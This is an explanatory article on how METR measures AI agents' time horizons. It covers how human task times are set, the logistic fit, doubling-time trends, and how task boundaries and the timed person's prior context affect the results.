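# What counts as the start and end of a task when measuring AI time horizons

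## How a time horizon is calculated and where human time enters

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. An AI agent here means a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files and work through many steps towards a goal. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its first time horizon estimates in March 2025 and has revised and extended them since.

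Human time provides a common unit for comparing very different models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because AI systems were exhausting individual benchmarks faster and faster, which made it hard to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025. There was also reason to expect task length to matter because, as METR's accompanying announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), observed, agents often seem to have the skills for each single step but to struggle with stringing many steps together. The data fitted this fairly well, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

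To measure a task's length, somebody has to time a person doing it and decide when the clock starts and stops.

### The tasks and the people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets.

- **SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of them the person picks out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. METR wrote this set so that it could measure models from before 2023.
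- **HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks, from one minute to 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.
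- **RE-Bench** has seven research problems in machine learning engineering, and METR counts every one of them as eight hours long.

METR then paid people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. The 2025 paper used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. According to METR's live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, baseliners generally get the same instructions and the same means of working as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

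People differ a lot in speed, so METR combines their times into one. The length of a task, written t, is normally the geometric mean of the successful baselines. If three people finish a task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three times multiplied together (20 × 60 × 180 = 216,000), which is 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 87 minutes, since the slowest person has a large effect on it. In a geometric mean, someone who takes three times as long as the middle person exactly offsets someone who takes a third as long. The geometric mean also suits the next step, which works with logarithms of time. If a fourth person gave up after five hours, t would still be 60 minutes, because only successes count.

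For some tasks, the human time is fixed in advance or estimated rather than measured. On RE-Bench, people get a fixed eight hours and differ in the score they reach. METR had no baselines for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their length.

### Fitting the curve

In the 2025 paper, each AI agent made about eight attempts at each task, and a program scored every attempt. Some tasks give a graded score, which METR converts into success or failure using a threshold that stands for human performance. For an HCAST task, the threshold is the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. For a RE-Bench task, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

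At this point METR has, for each agent, a long list of successes and failures, and next to each one the human length of the task. To this list it fits the following curve:

p = σ((log h − log t)·β)

- p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is a number for how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer.
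- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it converts zero into exactly one half.

METR knows t and whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and uses logistic regression, a standard procedure, to find the values of h and β that best fit those outcomes. Kwa and colleagues also weight the tasks so that a large family of similar ones does not dominate the result. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task that stands alone, rather than 16 times as much.

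When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, which is all that "50% horizon" means. For example, a hypothetical agent might have h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, with logarithms taken to base 2 so that each doubling of length counts as one unit. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the bracket equals 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the predicted success rate is σ(1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is about 23%.

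The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. This agent's predicted success rate is 80% for tasks about 24 minutes long, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They also found that the two grew at nearly the same rate.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and AI difficulty. The relation was close to the straight line that METR assumes, so human time is a reasonable scale for difficulty, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the relation was nearly flat. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from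 a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What the number means

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the question of what such a figure means. The 4 hours and 50 minutes are a person's working time, used to measure how hard the task is. They do not mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours before it goes wrong. The calculation does not use the time the AI spends on the task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things.

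An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate can differ from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

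A time horizon is also specific to a kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains, METR has found that horizons grow similarly but are much longer or shorter.

### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

To measure how fast horizons grow, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles. With the first task collection, TH1, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over six years, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts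 all the models' horizons in the same direction.

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of these had measured human times. For the period since 2019 the doubling time stayed the same, but this comparison had to borrow the old TH1 values for the earliest models. On more recent models the new tasks gave faster growth:

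| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models were largely the same, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. On the new collection, the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the two post-2023 figures overlap, so the table is weak evidence of a real change in pace between collections. The shorter doubling times for later periods are stronger evidence of a change in pace over time, since they appear in both columns.

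TH1.1 soon had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The collection had few very long tasks, and the human times for those were often guesses. Also, when an agent succeeds at nearly everything, the regression has very few failures from which to locate the 50% point, so widely different values of h fit almost equally well. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

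METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), introduced TH2, a new collection with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates.

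A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. It falls between TH1.1's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than an acceleration. Growth has still been considerably faster than the 2025 forecast. At one doubling every 207 days, o3's 110 minutes would have taken about 30 months to grow to a 40-hour week, but the working-week figure came 19 months after METR added o3 to its results in April 2025. This comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different task collections.

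### Where the hours come from

In the formula, t is the only input measured in hours. The probability p and β are pure numbers, and the outcomes of the AI's attempts are successes and failures. Because log h − log t is the logarithm of the ratio h/t, h gets both its unit and its size from t.

If METR changed its timing rules so that every task came out half as long, the agents' successes and failures would stay the same, and so would the fitted β, but every h would halve. An agent with a two-hour horizon would now have a one-hour horizon, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

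Errors in t that all point in one direction carry through to the horizon in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. Random errors can also bias horizons. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) expected noise in the task lengths to raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are near the limit of the task collection. One correction lowered these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

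The rules for timing the human are therefore part of the measurement. The start boundary is the rule for when the clock starts, including what the person knows and has installed at that moment. The end boundary is the rule for when it stops, including the standard the work must meet. If changing either boundary multiplies all task lengths by the same factor, it also multiplies every horizon by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. A change that lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones can alter the doubling time too.

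## What makes a piece of work one task

Evaluators have to decide how much work belongs to a task before they can time it. Fixing ten bugs in one program could count as ten short tasks or one long task. An agent that fixes nine of the bugs would have nine successes and one failure if each bug is a separate task, but only a single failure if all ten are one task.

METR wants each task to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. If splittable tasks were allowed, a designer could make a task as long as they liked by adding more pieces of the same kind.

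### Applying the criterion to hard cases

METR gives the example of 1,000 math problems that take an hour each, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Calling this a 1,000-hour task would be misleading, because the result would depend almost entirely on the pass mark. The hypothetical agent used earlier, with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 per doubling of length, solves a one-hour problem about 65% of the time. It would almost certainly pass if 500 correct answers were required, but would have practically no chance if all 1,000 were. Either way, the result would only show how good the agent is at one-hour problems.

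METR treats searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts the same way. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 670 hours to read it all, but 1,000 people could divide it up and finish in 40 minutes. The case is less clear if the answer depends on combining clues from distant parts of the text. Someone who reads only one part may not recognize a clue, so people could divide up the reading but not all of the reasoning.

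The typical long task METR has in mind is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. A second person can't work on the later faults in the meantime, because they don't appear until the earlier ones are fixed.

A months-long project under a manager meets only part of the criterion. The second week builds on the first, so nobody can split the project into independent weeks. But the project isn't self-contained, because the manager keeps supplying corrections and decisions.

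A single real-world request can also contain more than one task. When Kwa and colleagues tested three models on requests for changes to METR's own code, they split one request in two because it described two separate pieces of work. In five attempts at each half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scored zero on one and full marks on the other. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the original request would have counted as a failure every time.

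The SWAA tasks, at the short end of the scale, are fragments of larger jobs, since no one is hired only to pick out one shell script. Kwa and colleagues write that the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project can be done in ten minutes, and that the shortest tasks that could be economically relevant projects on their own take about an hour. The time horizon therefore measures small segments of work and whole projects on one scale.

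Two tasks can both meet the criterion and take equally long, yet differ in how much expertise and how many actions they require. David Rein of METR said on AXRP that one intuition behind using length is that it roughly tracks the number of actions a task requires. But one of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on taking many actions in sequence. A person has to know which published attacks might work and how to adapt them.

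### Serial labor and working hours

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, lead author on the 2025 paper, described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labor is work done in sequence, as when one person does all of it.

Some jobs take one person much longer than they would take a team, because not all of the steps have to be done in order. Suppose a program needs two components that take four hours each, plus two hours to join them. One person would need ten hours, but two people would need only six because they could build the components at the same time. METR times people working alone, so it would give this task a length of ten hours. The difference probably grows with project size, since large software projects usually have many parts that a team could build in parallel.

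Lengths are also in working hours rather than calendar time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 hours, because people can't work around the clock, so an agent with a "one-month horizon" has reached 167 hours rather than the roughly 730 in a calendar month. Getting to 730 hours would take about two more doublings, which is over 14 months at the original doubling time of 207 days, or nearly eight months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

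### Waiting, breaks and sleep

Measuring tasks in working hours leaves out sleep. A 16-hour task takes two working days, and the night between them isn't counted in the task's length, even if the person wakes up with the solution.

Short breaks are harder to classify. A full-time employee spends roughly 167 hours a month at work, including coffee breaks and interruptions. A baseliner who earns a bonus for beating other people's times probably works with fewer interruptions. If an eight-hour workday contains only six hours of focused work, a month contains about 125. The difference is less than half a doubling, so it would move a forecast by a few months at most.

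Waiting for a computer can matter much more. Suppose a person spends two hours writing a program that trains a model, and the training then runs for six hours. The task is two hours long if the clock stops during training and eight hours long if it keeps running. The predicted success rate for the agent with a two-hour horizon is 50% if the training time is excluded and 23% if it is included.

If task length is supposed to measure labor, time spent idly waiting for a training run shouldn't count. Waiting takes no skill, and an AI agent has to wait too. But people often use the time to study early results or plan the next experiment, which is work. Slow feedback can also make a task harder, because someone who has time for only three training runs has to choose them carefully.

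METR's choice of rule could therefore affect many of its machine learning tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that HCAST baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio, but their description includes no rule for pauses, breaks or waiting.

RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so waiting for training runs would affect the human score instead of the task length. If the clock runs during training, people have less time to improve their solutions. This lowers the average human score and the pass mark based on it, which makes the task easier for an AI agent to pass while its official length stays the same. Some of the seven RE-Bench tasks depend on training runs, including one in which the person fine-tunes GPT-2 into a chatbot.

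### Splitting and joining tasks

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it seems that it should be able to do a 16-hour task by doing eight hours of work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave a simple explanation of why it often can't. In Ord's model, an agent that has made it this far has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It also describes radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life:

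S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task of length t, and the 50% horizon, h, is the length at which that probability is 50%. Doubling the length squares the probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In this model, dividing the work differently doesn't change the chance of completing all of it. An hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed, or as one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks that must all succeed. Under METR's fitted curve, the division changes that chance a lot. The table below gives the chance that our agent, with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, completes four hours of work without any failure, assuming separate tasks are independent.

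| Four hours of work | METR's fitted curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One four-hour task | 35% | 25% |
| Two two-hour tasks | 25% | 25% |
| Eight half-hour tasks | 12% | 25% |
| 240 one-minute tasks | 2% | 25% |

METR's curve gives each of the eight half-hour tasks a 77% chance of success, so the chance of completing all eight is about 12% if the outcomes are independent. With a constant hazard, the chance is 84% for each task and about 25% for all eight.

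Under the fitted curve, a half-hour segment of a four-hour task can't be equivalent to an independent half-hour task. If it were, the agent would complete the four-hour task 12% of the time, rather than the 35% the curve predicts. To reach 35%, the agent would need an average chance of about 88% on each of the eight segments, given that it had completed the earlier ones.

One possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord adopted this view in 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Another possible reason is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks (the easy ones) and 30 minutes on the other half (the hard ones). The agent would still complete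 a random four-hour task about 36% of the time, but it would complete all of eight random half-hour tasks only about 8% of the time. This is because all the segments of an easy four-hour task are easy, while a random set of eight tasks will usually include several hard ones.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that the fitted curve cannot show how the agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the curve isn't too steep, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture in which the agent becomes more likely to fail as each task goes on. A curve with β = 0.6 is shallow enough. For a curve of METR's type, the constant-hazard mixture is possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for the horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured.

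There is good evidence that differences between tasks are at least part of the explanation. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Zhao also discusses an anonymous paper that used repeated attempts to allow for these differences and found that the risk of failure rises during a task. But that result depends on assuming that work is no harder in a long task than in a short one.

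Zhao tested an assumption of this kind directly, using chains of small sums in which each step needs the previous answer. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Three more experiments, including one on a different model, also found that models did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiments show that identical work can become harder when it is part of a longer task, but they used artificial tasks and small models, so the size of the effect may be quite different on METR's tasks.

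The fitted curve is also only approximate, especially between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found a nearly flat stretch. If that stretch were completely flat, our agent would succeed at a two-minute task 77% of the time, just as it does at a half-hour task. Its chance of succeeding at all of fifteen separate two-minute tasks would then be only about 2%, although they also add up to half an hour.

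Human times on short tasks roughly add up to the time for a long one, but multiplying an AI's success rates on the short tasks doesn't give its success rate on the long one. Someone with eight unrelated half-hour jobs can expect the agent to finish about six of them. The 12% chance of finishing all eight matters only if one failure spoils the rest.

### Projects that take months

Researchers have good reasons to assign lengths to very long projects. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a target for their forecast partly because of an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He expected an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for each task to exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. A scale that stopped at one working day would leave out most of this work.

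Fairly large errors in a project's length also need not change a forecast much. If the length is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date at which AI reaches it shifts by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the latest pace. Forecasts also no longer have to extend very far, since GPT-6 Astra is only about two doublings short of 167 hours, whereas OpenAI's o3 was six and a half short. In the January 2026 note, Kwa still counted the one-month forecast among the paper's most important results, along with the growth rate.

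The same note called speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks at that time were all self-contained, but most human projects of that length require collaboration. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or whether it could do the whole job independently. Kwa concluded that there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved repeated interaction with a human.

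Checking the work each week could make a very large difference. If an agent gets a week's work right half the time, its failure rate stays constant, and it gets no help, it would complete a four-week project one time in 16. If a manager caught every failure at the end of the week and told the agent to redo that week, the agent would always finish eventually. It would need an average of eight weekly attempts, compared with four if it never failed.

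It's also hard to measure how long such projects take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baselines for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would need over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For tasks of 167 hours, the same plan would need 16,700 hours, more than eight years of full-time work.

Estimates are easier to get but can disagree widely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* asked four AI models how long the median human AI researcher would need for 17 machine learning tasks, and their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold difference equals about a year of progress in time horizons at the latest pace. The post's author also estimated three of the tasks, and those estimates were three to eight times lower than the models', with the largest gap at the highest target scores.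 One reason the author gives is that people with weeks or months can find ingenious ways to do the work faster. The length of a long project therefore depends heavily on which approach a person thinks of.

A task length in months is most defensible for a project that one person could do alone from fixed instructions, and even then the estimate could be several times too high or too low. For a job with a manager, hours alone don't define the task, because the agent's chance of success also depends on how often the manager steps in and what they correct.

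## What the person already knows when the clock starts

A job that takes five minutes for a programmer who knows the code can take more than an hour for an equally able one who has never seen it. Anyone who defines the start of a task therefore has to decide what the person should already know at that point.

### Skill, domain knowledge and context

General skill is how well someone works across many tasks, such as how quickly they read code and how methodically they look for faults. Domain knowledge is what most specialists in a field know, such as what a common tool does or how a statistical method works. People take both from job to job. Context is knowledge of one project, and most of it becomes useless when they leave.

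Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. Their example is a maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of software, fixing a bug. The maintainer may guess the cause from similar past bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether their organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

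By this definition, the amount of context a task needs depends on how the instructions are written. If the maintainer adds where the fault probably is to the instructions, that knowledge counts as part of the task instead of context, and a newcomer can do the same work faster.

METR's baseliners have plenty of general skill. Most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues think they are much more skilled than the average software engineer. Their domain knowledge varies more. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, but many failed attempts seemed to come from a lack of expertise. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. Baseliners have almost no context for the tasks, but METR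 designs the tasks to need very little.

METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. The people METR timed were highly skilled, which shortens the measured times, but they lacked context, which lengthens them. METR expects the lack of context to have the larger effect, so its times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs.

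### Maintainers and contractors on the same issues

To see how much context matters in real work, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something in a program) from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's maintainers had resolved all five as part of their normal work, and METR recorded how long they took. Contractors from the baseliner pool then attempted some of the same issues, as did three AI models from 2024, which hadn't seen the issues in training.

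Maintainers scored the solutions by hand, as they would when reviewing a proposed change to the code:

- 0 if the solution was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before anyone could merge it into the program
- 0.75 if it had small blemishes but was good enough to merge
- 1 if it was ready to merge as it stood

Context helped with scoring too. Different maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors' scores.

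The table has six rows because METR split one request, Issue 9, in two. The AI columns give average scores over 5 to 12 attempts.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
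| 10 | 20 min | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 1 was an error message from a plotting program that couldn't find a file or folder. The maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and the contractor in 81, both with full marks. The full text of Issue 8 was one sentence about the hierarchical bootstrapping not reweighting runs. Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by redrawing the data at random many times. A maintainer would know which weights the issue referred to and where to find the code, but a contractor would have to work out both.

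Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The low end comes from Issue 8, which took the contractor 113 minutes and the maintainer 20, a ratio of 5.7. But the contractor's solution scored only 0.25 and still needed changes, while the maintainer's was ready to merge. The two times therefore have different end points. Finishing the solution would have taken the contractor longer, so the real ratio is more than 5.7.

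The other ratios are also imprecise. Every maintainer time is a multiple of five minutes, which suggests rounding. If the maintainer took three minutes on Issue 1, the ratio is 27 rather than 16, and if they took seven minutes, it's 12.

### Whose time predicts the AI's success?

Kwa and colleagues found that the AI models did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A rough calculation for the four issues with both a maintainer's and a contractor's time is consistent with this. It uses METR's fitted curve with each model's horizon from the 2025 paper (9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1) and the slope from the earlier examples, β = 0.6.

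| Model | Success predicted from maintainer time | Success predicted from contractor time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The average scores include partial credit, so they are not exactly success rates, but they are much closer to the predictions from contractor time for all three models.

Neither the maintainers' times nor the contractors' times explain which issues the models solved. Issues 9-2 and 11 each took a maintainer about five minutes, and took the contractors 69 and 93 minutes respectively. Yet o1 averaged a score of 0.85 on Issue 9-2 and zero on Issue 11, which only involved writing simple comments in ten files. No model fully succeeded at Issue 11 in about 30 attempts.

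Contractors often lacked domain knowledge, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking data and models) or "what is bootstrapping again?" Some of their extra time came from these gaps, so the ratios of 5 to 18 don't measure the effect of context alone. The models knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. A contractor who already knew DVC and bootstrapping would probably have been faster, and contractor time might then have matched the models' results less well.

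Five issues from one repository can't establish a general rule. Only four have a contractor time, one of those times is for a slightly different version, and each comes from a single attempt by one person. Repeated AI attempts on the same issue add less information than attempts on different issues would, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given issue. With four issues, a different result on one could change a model's average by up to 25 percentage points. The study is fairly good evidence that context can matter a lot on short, real tasks, but weak evidence about how much it matters on average.

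The differences in minutes are more uniform than the ratios. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers on the four issues. This would make sense if a newcomer needed about 80 minutes to learn the repository and its tools, and could then work at nearly the maintainer's speed. If so, the ratio would shrink quickly on longer tasks. Issue 9-1, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, would take a contractor about 315, or 1.3 times as long. But longer tasks often involve more of a project, so the learning time may grow with them. A contractor time for Issue 9-1 could help show which is right, but METR has none.

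### The SWE-bench Verified doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of issues from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Its makers asked annotators to estimate how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the codebase. The annotators chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

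To check these estimates, METR had its own baseliners attempt six of the tasks. The four in the easiest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The two in the one-to-four-hour range each took between two and three hours. So the estimates were about right for the harder tasks but much too low for most of the easy ones. A few hours of familiarity would save a much larger share of the time on a small fix than on an afternoon's work.

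To calculate horizons, METR converted each range to a single number by taking the geometric mean of its two ends. For the easiest tasks this gave 3.9 minutes, which implies that METR used one minute as the lower end. That choice explains only part of the gap between 3.9 and 33 minutes, because even the upper end of the range is less than half the time the baseliners needed.

Measured with the annotators' times, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.2 to 51 minutes, but only four- to fivefold on METR's tasks, from 8.6 to 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotations could explain the difference. Times that are too low for easy tasks reduce the horizons of weaker models most, which makes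 the trend steeper.

METR's six timed tasks allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. According to the annotations, the harder tasks were about 31 times as long as the easy ones (120 minutes against 3.9), but the contractors took only four times as long on them (132 minutes against 33). So about five doublings of annotated time correspond to two doublings of contractor time, and a doubling time of 70 days in annotated time becomes about 170 days in contractor time.

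Six tasks are far too few to trust the 170-day estimate. Still, it suggests that the choice of reference person could account for the whole gap between 70 and 143 days, even if the models were improving at the same rate. The SWE-bench trend was also based on only six models.

### Is it fair to time a newcomer?

METR times people without context because the AI agent doesn't have any either. The agent gets the instructions and some files, and has to work out the rest during the attempt. A maintainer has done this learning before the clock starts, perhaps over several years. If METR used the maintainer's five minutes as the length of Issue 1, it would leave out work that the agent still had to do. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained partly so that they are fair to both people and agents.

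There is also a practical reason for timing newcomers. METR made up many of its tasks, so no experienced maintainer exists for them, and anyone it hired would be new to the work.

An AI starts with far broader domain knowledge than any one person, and for public software it may also know the codebase. A model trained on code from the internet has probably seen much of Django, along with discussions of its bugs, whereas a contractor may be opening the code for the first time. On such tasks, using a newcomer's time as the baseline favors the AI.

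The SWE-bench results give this objection some support. Converted to contractor time in the same rough way, o1's SWE-bench horizon is about 93 minutes, compared with 39 on METR's own tasks. The other five models' horizons are also roughly two to four times higher on SWE-bench. This fits the idea that seeing these projects in training helps models, though the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, and the conversion again depends on six timed tasks. The objection is weaker for private code. The models had never seen METR's internal issues and did much worse on them than a maintainer would.

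The same starting information also may not help people and AI equally. In one of METR's tasks, the person or agent has to answer a question from a collection of files. The original question included the name of the report that contained the answer, and people took 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues then removed the report's name from the question and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People now took 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. Under METR's curve with β = 0.6, the extra length should have lowered it to about 21%.

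This happened because the question called the document the "AR report", but its name was the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, o1 searched more widely and found the report more often. This is an example of information that made a task easier for people and harder for an AI, but one task with about a hundred AI attempts is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

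#### What employers want to know

Another objection is that employers mostly care about experienced staff. If an AI resolves Issue 1 by itself, it completes an 81-minute task by METR's rules but saves the maintainer only five minutes. METR accepts this limit and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's day-to-day work. This is part of a wider complaint about how METR's tasks relate to real jobs. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI news publication Transformer, puts "task unrealism" first in its list of problems.

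Contractor time and maintainer time are useful for different purposes. Contractor time seems better for predicting whether an AI will succeed at an unfamiliar task, based on the limited evidence available. The labor an AI saves a company depends on how long the task would take the person who would otherwise do it, who often has a lot of context.

The difference is large on short issues. Dividing o1's 39-minute horizon by the ratios METR found, 5 to 18, gives only about two to eight minutes in maintainer time. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, making up that difference would take 8 to 15 months.

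The difference could be much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of about a working week. If a newcomer needs 80 minutes to learn a project whatever the task, that adds only about 3% to a 40-hour job. But if newcomers are also several times slower on week-long tasks, the horizon in experienced workers' time could be a day or less. METR has timed only a handful of tasks with both kinds of worker, or checked them against estimates for an engineer who knows the project, and all of them are far too short to show which is closer to the truth.

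In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier METR trial in which experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. The data came from February to June 2025, and during that period METR added o3, with its 110-minute horizon, to its results. So a horizon of an hour or two for low-context work didn't mean that AI tools would speed up experienced people. The trial isn't a direct test of context, though, because it measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

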